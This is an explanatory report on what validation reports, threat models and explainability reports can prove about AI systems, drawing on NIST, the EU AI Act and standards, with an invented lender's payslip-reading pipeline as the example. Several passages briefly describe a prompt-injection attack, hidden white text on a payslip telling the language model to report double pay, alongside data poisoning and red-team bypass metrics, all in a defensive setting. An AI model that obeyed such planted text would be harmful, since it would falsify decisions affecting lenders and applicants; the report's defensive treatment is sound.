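# Evidence for trustworthy AI: what validation reports, threat models and explainability reports can prove

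## What does it mean to show that an AI system has a trustworthy characteristic?

Trustworthy AI is the usual name, in engineering and public policy, for AI systems that people have good grounds to rely on. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". By that definition, a system has to work well and someone has to be able to check that it does. Organizations that build or buy AI systems therefore have to demonstrate the systems' characteristics to customers and auditors, sometimes because the law requires it, and they mostly use documents to do so. A validation report records whether the system suits its purpose. A threat model sets out who might attack the system, by what route, and what the defenses are. An explainability report describes how the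 system arrives at its outputs.

Readers can judge a validation report, threat model or explainability report only if they know which property it is supposed to establish. One widely used list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; privacy-enhanced, meaning that it protects privacy; and fair, which includes keeping harmful bias under control.

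Safety here means that under defined conditions the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Transparency is the extent to which information about the system and its outputs reaches the people who deal with the system, and NIST treats it as a precondition for accountability. Privacy covers anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information. Fairness concerns discrimination, and NIST warns that reducing a system's biases does not necessarily make it fair. For example, a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

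NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of those subjects appears in the definitions below.

NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, and NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. NIST explains this only briefly, saying that inaccurate or unreliable systems create and increase risk, but one of its examples of an undesirable system is secure, private, transparent and inaccurate. The other characteristics protect, describe or constrain something that the system does. If a credit score has no relation to whether people repay, protecting it from hackers or faithfully explaining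 how the software computed it does not make it useful. Validity and reliability are not enough, though. NIST also considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable, as well as highly secure but unfair ones. It also expects tradeoffs between the characteristics, for instance between predictive accuracy and interpretability. Measurement can reveal such a tradeoff, but settling it requires a judgment about values that a test report cannot supply.

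The rest of this report covers three of the seven characteristics and the customary document for each: valid and reliable (the validation report), secure and resilient (the threat model), and explainable and interpretable (the explainability report).

### An invented lending system

The example used here to illustrate the definitions is a lender that offers personal loans online. The lender and all figures about it are invented. Applicants fill in a form and upload recent payslips as scans or phone photographs. The lender's software has six parts that matter for evidence.

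| Component | What it is or does |
|---|---|
| Training data | Records of past loans, with a note of who repaid; the scoring model learned from these |
| Test data | Past loans and payslips that the developers kept out of training, for use in tests |
| Input filter | Checks each upload and blocks damaged files, files that are not payslips, and files with text meant to manipulate the language model |
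| Language model | Reads the payslip and returns the employer, the date and the net monthly pay; the lender bought it from a supplier and has never seen its training data |
| Scoring model | Combines the pay figure with the application form and estimates the probability that the applicant will default within twelve months |
| Reason generator | Gives the applicant the main reasons for the decision |

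Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe this kind of arrangement as modular, in which separately trained components pass intermediate outputs along a chain, usually with ordinary software in between. They note that errors can travel down the chain. Suppose the language model misplaces a decimal point. The scoring model and the reason generator then both work as intended, but from a false income, so a well-paid applicant receives a wrong decision and is wrongly told that their pay is too low.

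### What the three groups mean

Validation is "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST takes the wording from the quality-management standard ISO 9000. A claim that a system is valid is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use. A scoring model that is valid for one-year loans to salaried employees may be useless for the self-employed, even though the software is the same.

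Verification is different from validation. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the outline of a future international standard, defines verification as checking that a system meets the specification its developers were building to. Suppose the specification tells the language model to return the net pay printed on the latest payslip. If tests show that it does, verification succeeds. But the lender wants to know what applicants can afford each month, and many December payslips include a bonus. The component then meets its specification but gives the scoring model an income that the applicant will not receive again for a year. Validation can catch this mistake, but verification cannot, because the mistake is in the specification. NIST adds that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organization's own requirements. A supplier can therefore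 verify the language model alone, but cannot validate it for this lender without learning a good deal about the lender's business.

Verification and validation are both kinds of evaluation, NIST's umbrella term, and testing is one of several methods for carrying them out. But usage varies. Levene and colleagues, writing for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, tie verification to a model's design and validation to its evaluation before deployment. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, released in August 2026, still invited comments on how to define all these terms. It is therefore safer to judge a report by what its evaluators checked than by the word in its title.

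Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a stated period and under stated conditions. A payslip reader that does well in a March test but stalls at the end of every month, when most people upload their payslips, is not reliable. A sorting program that puts one list in the wrong order has a bug, but Levene and colleagues point out that an AI system's accuracy is the proportion of its decisions that are correct, and that some wrong ones are expected. Someone therefore has to decide, before looking at the results, how many errors, and of what kind, amount to a failure.

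NIST defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use. It defines resilience narrowly as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and more broadly to include withstanding the event and degrading "safely and gracefully". In the broader sense, which is more useful, a resilient system can keep working, fail safely or recover after an attack or an unexpected change. NIST treats resilience as part of security, but many of the events that test it are not attacks. An applicant who hides white text on a payslip, instructing the language model to report double the pay, is attacking the system's integrity, and the input filter is a security mechanism against that. A large payroll company that redesigns its payslips overnight is not attacking the system, but the change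 still tests its resilience. A resilient system sends the unfamiliar layouts to a human clerk and keeps working.

Explainability and interpretability are the two characteristics that people most easily confuse. NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose. In NIST's account, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what it means for the user. If a lender uses an AI system to score loan applications, explainability covers which inputs raised or lowered the score, and by how much. Interpretability covers whether a rejected applicant understands that three months in a new job counted against them, and that the same application might succeed next year. A lender can have either without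 the other. Its engineers may have a complete description of the mechanism that the applicant cannot understand, or it may send the applicant a clear letter giving reasons that had no part in the decision.

### Claims that can have evidence

A statement that the lender's system has any of these properties is a claim. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a notation that engineers use for safety cases, defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. Evidence is recorded, checkable information that makes the claim more or less likely to be true. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and an evidence artifact is the document or file that contains the evidence. If the claim is that the language model reads phone photographs correctly, the evidence is the results of a test on photographs, the artifact is the test report or log file, and the argument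 is that the test photographs resemble the ones applicants upload.

Authors often leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. Adelard permits this where the intended audience understands the link well, but with AI systems the argument is often the weakest part. If the lender's staff took the test photographs in a bright office with new phones, the results can be genuine and still be weak evidence of how the system handles a picture taken on a kitchen table at night.

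OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022), a standard from a computer-industry consortium, defines evidence as information or artifacts that someone presents to show that a claim is true. An auditor needs a broader notion than that. A failed test is evidence as well, and a file from which the author has removed the failures is misleading even if every page left in it is accurate. (The same standard does provide a symbol for counter-evidence, so its authors had thought of this.)

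Many statements about AI systems cannot have evidence at all, for or against. Take this one:

> The model is robust.

The lender's system contains more than one model, and the sentence does not identify any of them or define "robust". NIST adopts the ISO/IEC definition, which is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and extends it to unanticipated uses, where the system should at least keep harm to people small. Levene and colleagues observe that people in machine learning often mean something much narrower, that random noise in the input does not change the output. A developer could add some speckle to the payslip images, see no change, and write the sentence in good faith. A bank manager could read it as a promise that the credit scores will stay reliable in a recession. A test result supports a claim only if a different result would have counted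 against it. No result would count against this sentence, because the developer could always switch to another meaning of "robust".

Compare:

> In version 2.3 of the payslip-reading language model, the share of payslips with correctly read net pay is at most 2 percentage points lower on phone photographs tilted by up to 15 degrees than on flat scans of the same payslips.

This claim specifies a component, a version, a measure, a threshold and the conditions. A test on 2,000 payslips that gives 98.5% on the scans and 97.4% on the photographs supports the claim. A result of 93% on the photographs would count against it. Rushby (2024), in a technical note with Robin Bloomfield on assurance methods, asks for claims of this kind, which are precise statements about a system and its environment that each make a single point. They may be about probability, for example that a system fails on fewer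 than one demand in 10,000.

The testable claim also covers far less than the vague one, leaving out bad light, creased paper and recessions. A language model that is right on 60% of scans and 59% of photographs would satisfy it, so the lender needs a separate claim about accuracy. In its outline, NIST requires evaluators to turn characteristics such as "valid and reliable" into variables they can measure, but warns that simplifying a rich concept may make the measure more consistent but less valid, because it no longer captures what people meant by the word. NIST adds that some objectives may never become fully testable. An honest author can make several narrow claims and state next to them what could not be measured.

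### Evidence of a process and evidence of a property

Adelard's examples of claims include "Unit testing is complete" and a statement that a system is adequately safe during shutdown. A signed checklist may be excellent evidence that unit testing is complete, but it is poor evidence that the system is safe, since the team may have completed the tests and seen half of them fail, or tested the wrong things. OMG accepts records about process, product and people as evidence, which is reasonable as long as one checks which claim each record supports.

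In the lender's case, a threat model signed by five people is good evidence that they met to consider attacks, but it does not show that the input filter stops hidden text. To show that, someone has to put hidden text on a few hundred payslips and try to get them past the filter. A cybersecurity risk specialist, writing in Corporate Compliance Insights about NIST's August 2026 draft, described how organizations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk.

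Formal standards alone do not close this gap. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* sets minimum requirements for an assurance case, a structured argument that a whole system has some property. Its scope clause limits these requirements to the existence and structure of the case's contents, not their quality, so a case can conform to the standard and rest on bad tests. Process records still have some value. A team with no record of any testing has given no grounds for confidence, and a careful process makes a good result more likely. But a signed form does not establish how much more likely, which is a separate claim.

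### Questions to ask of any artifact

Evidence should concern the same component, version and conditions as the claim it supports. For example, a supplier's high score for reading English invoices is weak evidence that its system reads Portuguese payslips accurately. NIST describes an organization that treats the security of its system as the security of its model. The findings leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they do not describe the system's security. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* (the page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where it once used "AI") adds that each characteristic needs its own portfolio of measurements, and that the way to measure a component can change with its context.

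Twenty correct payslips out of twenty may not be sufficient evidence that a language model is reliable, because a model that is right only 90% of the time will get all twenty right about once in eight attempts. Results for AI systems are mostly probabilistic, so the artifact should show how uncertain they are. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, NIST's 2026 draft on benchmark tests recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers.

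NIST considers evaluation results valid only for a limited time, especially for AI, because the environment changes and some systems keep learning. A March report on version 2.3 is weak evidence about the version the supplier installed in June. It may no longer be accurate even for version 2.3 if applicants have started uploading a different kind of payslip.

To judge whether evidence is independent, a reader needs to know who ran the test, who paid for it and who picked the test data. NIST lists the independence of assessors among the things an organization has to secure. The same outline also shows a drawback of independence. The developer knows the model best, while the user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. An outside assessor may start with neither kind of knowledge. The developer's own tests are therefore worth reading, provided that someone without a stake in the result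 can check them.

The last question is whether another team could reproduce the result with the same version, data and procedure. A language model may give two different answers to the same payslip, so reproducing the result here means getting about the same share of correct answers, and the artifact has to record the settings and instructions that the testers used. In its January 2026 notice for the draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". An auditor can therefore expect some honest reports to fail on this question.

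## Which laws and standards ask for this evidence, and what must it contain?

The laws and standards that call for this evidence differ in legal force. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, as is its companion, the *AI RMF Playbook*, which suggests actions for each outcome in the framework. The EU's AI Act is a law that requires detailed documentation, though the main requirements do not apply yet. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI, and outside bodies certify organizations against it. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft written for NIST and numbered AI 300-1, provides templates that organizations can use to describe datasets and models. The United States also has separate rules for medical devices and bank models.

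| Instrument | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient | Explainable and interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework and Playbook (voluntary) | MEASURE 2.5: a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, with its limits on record. Suggested evidence: confidence intervals, robustness and reliability measures, logs of use outside the valid range | MEASURE 2.7: a documented evaluation. Suggested evidence: red-team results, downtime, response times, time needed to bypass a defense | MEASURE 2.9: an explanation of the model and an interpretation of the output in context. Suggested evidence: descriptions suited to the reader's role and skill |
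| EU AI Act (law; high-risk duties start in December 2027) | Article 15: appropriate accuracy and robustness. Annex IV: test procedures, data and metrics, test logs, dated and signed test reports | Article 15: resilience to faults and attacks. Annex IV: the cybersecurity measures in place | Article 13: instructions that let users interpret the output. Annex IV: the system's general logic and main design choices |
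| NIST AI 300-1 (voluntary draft) | Optional "Evaluation" field | No separate field; risk analyses can go under "Evaluation" | Optional "Design" field for models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, certifiable) | Documented verification and validation measures, with criteria for their use | Risk assessment and a plan for treating the risks | Documentation and information for users |
| US medical devices (law and guidance) | Validation of the design for its intended use | Threat model and security tests | Labeling for users |
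| US bank models (2011 guidance) | Review of the model's logic, monitoring, comparison of forecasts with outcomes | Little about attacks on models | Documentation that a newcomer to the model can follow |

### What NIST suggests

NIST's framework groups numbered outcomes under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. MEASURE 2.5 covers validity and reliability. The NIST Playbook splits validity into three forms. Construct validity means that a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Internal validity means that no outside factor is distorting the result, and external validity means that the result holds beyond the conditions of training. External validity is a problem for the invented lender because it has repayment records only for people who received a loan. A scoring model can do well on those records and still misjudge applicants like those the lender used to turn away.

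NIST also suggests that organizations write down the assumptions behind each measure and report how much results vary. They should watch for cases where the system operates outside its limits, and log the input and configuration each time. If someone uploads a payslip in an untested language, the lender should be able to find that upload later and see what the software did with it.

For MEASURE 2.7, which covers security and resilience, NIST mostly suggests evidence from attempts to break the system. In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers, and NIST advises recording the range of conditions they tried as well as the results. One of its metrics is time-to-bypass, which is how long an attacker needs to get past a defense. NIST also recommends security audits of third parties and treats a supplier's failure to provide relevant security information as a warning sign. This applies to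 the lender because it bought its language model.

MEASURE 2.9 covers explanation of the model and interpretation of the system's output. This distinction matters when a system has several models. For example, a complete explanation of the lender's scoring model would not reveal that the payslip reader had supplied a false income. Elsewhere in the Playbook, NIST suggests testing explanations on different audiences, including the people the system makes decisions about.

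NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organizations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. The claim "we follow the NIST framework" is therefore almost as hard to test as "the model is robust". An auditor can check the claim once the organization names the outcomes it worked toward and produces evidence for each.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

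The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. If the lender has customers in the EU, its system is high-risk. The lender also counts as the system's provider, which must produce the documentation, because it put the system together and uses it under its own name.

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The current text comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The documentation must "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" with the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. It must contain at least the elements in Annex IV. Small and medium-sized firms may provide those elements in a simplified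 form, using a template that the Commission must supply.

Annex IV covers the whole system. The provider must describe the system's intended purpose and version, its architecture and how its software components feed into one another, the origin of the training data, and any third-party models or tools. For validity, the annex requires the validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination. It also requires test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

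Logs, dates and signatures make test results easier to check, but they don't ensure that the test was a good one. An auditor can use a log to recount the errors and see whether anyone left out a bad run, and a date to match the report to a version of the software. A signature identifies someone who can answer questions about the test.

The Act does not set a minimum score either. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider chooses the metrics, explains in the technical documentation why they suit the system, and declares the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. An auditor therefore has to judge the choice of metric as well as the score. For example, the payslip reader could easily score well on the share of payslips with the right employer name, but that score would be almost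 no evidence that it reads the income correctly.

Article 15 lists attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and inputs designed to make a model err. The hidden white text on a payslip is an example of the second. Annex IV requires a description of the cybersecurity measures and of the provider's risk management, but neither it nor NIST's MEASURE 2.7 mentions a threat model. In practice it is hard to do without one, because nobody can tell from a list of defenses whether they are the right ones.

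A high-risk AI system can also satisfy this requirement through the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements. If the system is covered by that law and meets its conditions for high-risk AI systems, authorities must treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This does not apply to Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

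Article 13 is about the people who use the system, whom the Act calls deployers. They must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, so the provider has to give them instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its capacity to explain its output. In the lender's case the readers are its own loan officers. (A rejected applicant's right to an explanation is in a separate article.)

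A lender that bought its language model cannot write all of this alone. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and the supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The lender would do well to ask for test results on payslips or similar documents, notice of every new version, and enough access to run its own tests.

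### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product laws in Annex I.

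There is also a grace period for systems already in use. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a system into service before the relevant date, the requirements do not apply to that type and model unless its design changes significantly. The lender could start using its system in mid-2027 and need no Annex IV documentation in 2028, until it made a significant change such as replacing the scoring model. For several years, a system in Europe may therefore lack this documentation simply because it entered service before the relevant date.

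### What a presumption of conformity gives a provider

The Act states requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonized standards, which the European Commission requests and private standards bodies write. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management systems, meaning the policies, procedures and responsibilities a provider uses to make sure its work complies, and it applies to providers in any sector. The Commission then published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard became applicable on October 14, 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

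Publication in the Official Journal gives a standard a legal effect called presumption of conformity. The European Commission, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, explained that manufacturers who rely on such a standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation. A provider that follows the standard does not have to devise its own way of meeting the requirement and persuade the authorities that it is good enough. This saves a lot of work and uncertainty, particularly when the law uses a term as open as "appropriate".

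The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* paraphrases Article 40. EN 18286 supports Article 17, on quality management. Suppose the lender tests every new version of the payslip reader on phone photographs, under a procedure that meets the standard, and the latest version gets the net pay right on only 70% of them. Even if the lender's quality management is in perfect order, the presumption does not cover Article 15, which requires the lender to show that 70% is an appropriate level of accuracy.

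Even for quality management, someone has to check that the provider follows the standard, and in the lender's case that would be the lender itself. According to the European Union's 2026 amendment, biometric systems are the only high-risk uses in Annex III that currently involve outside assessment bodies. A customer or auditor who reads "in conformity with EN 18286" in a credit-scoring file should therefore ask who assessed the conformity.

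ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, also concerns management. An organization that adopts it sets policies, assesses risks and the impact of its AI systems on people, and improves its procedures over time. One of the standard's controls is to define and document verification and validation measures for an AI system. But the organization can leave out controls it considers unnecessary if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability, which an auditor should read together with the certificate. The certificate is evidence of how the organization works, so a claim about the payslip reader's error rate still needs a test of the payslip reader.

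An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The EU's AI Office said in May 2024 that the international standard did not completely match the Act as adopted, according to adamleonsmith's post on the draft European standard, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. That helps explain why the Europeans wrote a separate standard on a similar subject.

### Who writes the European standards

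If following a standard is to count as meeting the law, it matters who wrote the standard and whether outsiders can see how. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, and the committees' minutes and working documents to be made public. When the group asked for some of this material, the responsible Commission department said it had no documents showing whom the experts worked for.

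The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on November 25, 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use its influence to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Her office made the request public on November 27 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

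The European Commission had defended its position months earlier, in a detailed response sent to the Ombudsman on February 12, 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). It described standardization as a private activity that works by consensus, and said that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU law and matches the legislation. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the AI committee, where they advise on the law but don't draft or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. After a standard is published, EU governments and the European Parliament can still object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

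These safeguards operate between institutions. An outside reader still cannot find out from the finished standard why a committee chose one test over another, or which companies argued for that choice. The Ombudsman's suggestions would help only if the standards bodies act on them.

### NIST's draft templates

Amironesei and Dunietz focus more narrowly on the documents that organizations publish about their datasets and models. Their dataset template has seven fields and their model template has eight, covering topics such as intended use, training, evaluation and maintenance. The only compulsory field in each template is "Identifying Descriptors", which must contain enough information to identify the dataset or model. "Evaluation", the field for evidence about quality and fitness for use, is optional.

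A document could thus conform to the draft by giving only a model's name and version. However, the draft does require information to be in the right place. Any evaluation results must appear under "Evaluation", where readers can find them and compare them with other models' results. Any interested party can also write a profile, an add-on that makes optional fields compulsory for a particular sector or country. An association of lenders could write one that requires test results for every scoring model.

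The draft also recommends eight qualities for the documents themselves. Correctness means that the information is factual, technically precise and based on evidence. Freshness means that a document presented as current matches the latest version, and if it includes results from after release, it should show when it was last updated. A document should also be understandable, sufficiently detailed, free of irrelevant or confidential material, consistent with other documents of its kind, easy to find and easy to maintain. All eight are "should" provisions, the standards term for recommendations, so a document can conform without them.

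Some of these qualities conflict, as the draft acknowledges. The more a document contains, the harder it is to keep current, and details about evaluation results that help a buyer can also help an attacker. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less thorough than those an organization gives customers or regulators. An auditor who finds a gap in a public document should ask for the internal version before concluding that the evidence does not exist.

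The draft leaves out whole AI systems because, according to NIST, documentation practices at that level are less mature and there is too little literature to build a standard on. It defines a model as just its architecture and parameters, excluding the filters and other software that usually accompany it. NIST considered including some of these parts but found no principled basis for choosing which ones.

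The templates fit the lender's training data, test data, language model and scoring model, but not the input filter as a part of the system or the connections through which a misread income reaches the scoring model. Annex IV does require a description of the architecture and of how the components work together. European providers will therefore have to write documents of a kind that NIST considers too immature to standardize, and auditors should expect them to vary widely.

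NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 16, 2026. It plans to submit a final version to the US committee that takes part in international AI standardization. The text may change considerably before it becomes an ISO/IEC standard.

### Medical devices and bank models in the United States

Makers of medical devices face more specific demands for security evidence. Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, which requires makers to validate a device's design for its intended use and keep records of the result. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet must also submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of the software components.

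The FDA's non-binding guidance on cybersecurity submissions recommends a threat model that covers the whole system in which the device operates. It also recommends security tests, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. A penetration test report should describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the tests, the methods and the findings. The lender could use the same list for its tests of the input filter.

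For bank models, the classic text is SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's April 2011 letter on model risk, which NIST lists among the Playbook's references. Bank supervisors amend and replace such letters, so a validation report should give the number and date of the guidance it follows. SR 11-7 described validation as a review of whether the model's design makes sense, continuous monitoring, and a comparison of the model's forecasts with what happened. People with no stake in the model were to do the critical work, and they needed enough expertise and standing in the bank to get problems fixed. For the lender's scoring model, comparing forecasts with outcomes would mean counting how many of the people given a 4% chance of default had defaulted twelve months later.

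## What must a validation report show before a system can be called valid?

Since a system is valid only for a particular use, a validation report has to connect its accuracy figures to that use and give readers enough detail about the test to judge it. Suppose the invented lender wants to install version 2.4 of its payslip reader, and its staff validate it first. In outline, their report might look like this:

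| Part | What the lender's staff wrote |
|---|---|
| Intended use and users | Reads monthly net pay from the payslips that loan applicants upload. The scoring model uses the figure, and loan officers see it next to the payslip |
| Requirement and threshold | Correct on at least 95% of all payslips and at least 90% of handwritten ones. The head of lending signed both thresholds a week before the test |
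| Measure | A reading is correct if it matches the net pay that two clerks, working separately, found on the same payslip |
| Test data | A random sample of 2,000 payslips from the January and February uploads. Nobody used them to train or adjust the reader |
| Results | 1,920 of 2,000 correct, or 96% (95% confidence interval: 95.1% to 96.9%) |
| Results by subgroup | Handwritten payslips: 88 of 100 correct, or 88% (82% to 94%) |
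| Known limits | No payslips in foreign languages, and none of the uploads that the input filter blocked |
| Testers | The lender's risk team, which did not choose or set up the reader |

### The requirement and its threshold

The report should say who will use the system, because that affects how accurate the system needs to be. A loan officer who sees the payslip next to the figure extracted from it can catch a mistake that would go unnoticed in an automatic process.

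NIST leaves the exact threshold to human judgment. If the lender gets 4,000 applications a month, 95% accuracy means the scoring model uses a wrong pay figure for about 200 of them. The lender has to decide whether its loan officers can catch that many errors.

If the staff chose a threshold after seeing a result of 88% for handwritten payslips, they could set it at 85% and report success. A dated signature helps an auditor rule this out.

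### Does the test measure the right thing?

Construct validity is whether a test measures the intended concept. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can observe directly, and it also applies to payslips. The lender's test counts a reading as correct if it matches the net pay on the document, which is a good measure of reading. But the lender wants to know the applicant's regular income, and a reader that copies a figure inflated by a December bonus is still marked correct. The 96% therefore supports a claim about reading payslips, but to support one about income, the staff would also have to compare the figures with something like three months of bank statements.

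Published tests of language models often have similar problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The researchers started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them down by keyword, then with a language model, and finally by hand. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including how its developers defined the ability they wanted to measure and how they chose the tasks.

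Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages depend partly on who reviewed the papers. Two experts reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review. Still, a buyer should not assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

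Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether a test also measures something unintended. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, is supposed to test reasoning, but a model can also fail by making an arithmetic error. The lender's test could also be measuring formatting. Most of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on exact matching, which requires the answer to be identical to the reference. If the clerks wrote "2,450.00" and the reader returned "2450", a scoring program that compares the text exactly would count an error.

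The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, built on a NIST draft to write *Best Practice* (2026), which recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. The lender's staff should also read the 80 failures. If half of them are only formatting differences, the reader is more accurate than its score suggests.

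A single percentage also counts all errors equally. A reading that is one cent off does no harm, but a misplaced decimal point can lead the lender to refuse someone a loan. The lender could add a separate limit, for example that no more than 0.5% of readings may be off by more than a tenth. The best measure also depends on the user's aims. The international guidance gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer worried about missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of strong candidates that the software finds, while one who wants to avoid interviewing weak candidates should look at precision, the share of the software's picks who are strong.

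### Where the test data come from

A model can do well on examples it has already seen without being able to handle new ones, so test data must be independent of the data used to build the system. Storing the two sets separately is not enough. Suppose the staff used a woman's January payslip to refine the instructions they give the language model, and her February payslip is in the test. The two documents are almost identical, so the February one barely tests whether the system can handle new payslips. The test data also becomes less independent each time the staff change the instructions and run the same test again, because they fit the system a little more closely to those 2,000 payslips.

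Test data should also resemble what the system will meet in use. NIST says that developers should always pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions, and document how they ran the test. At least 27% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever data are easy to get. They give the example of a math exam taken without calculators. The numbers in it were chosen to be easy to work with, so a good result would not predict how a model performs with larger ones.

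The lender's random sample of recent uploads avoids this problem for the months it covers, but it cannot represent an employer that changes its payslips in April.

### What 96% and 88% can support

The lender has already dealt with the applicants behind these 2,000 payslips, and wants to know how the payslip reader will do on the next ones. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because another random sample of payslips would have given a slightly different score.

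A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. To calculate one, the staff score each payslip 1 if the reading is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They take the standard deviation of the scores and divide it by the square root of the number of payslips, which gives the standard error. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the result:

- For all payslips, the standard deviation is √(0.96 × 0.04), or about 0.196. Dividing by √2,000 gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so the interval is 96% plus or minus 0.9 points.
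- For handwritten payslips, the standard deviation is √(0.88 × 0.12), or about 0.325. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 3.2 points, so the interval is 88% plus or minus 6.4 points.

If the staff repeated the test with many new samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true accuracy. NIST considers this simple method valid for generalized accuracy, though it gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

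| Claim about version 2.4 | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| It reads at least 95% of payslips correctly | Supported: the whole interval is above 95% |
| It reads at least 96% of payslips correctly | Not established: the true figure could be as low as 95.1% |
| It reads at least 90% of handwritten payslips correctly | Not established and not ruled out: 90% is inside the interval |
| It reads handwritten payslips as well as printed ones | Contradicted: 88% against 96.4% for the other 1,900, a gap larger than chance would explain |
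| It tells the lender what applicants regularly earn | Not tested |

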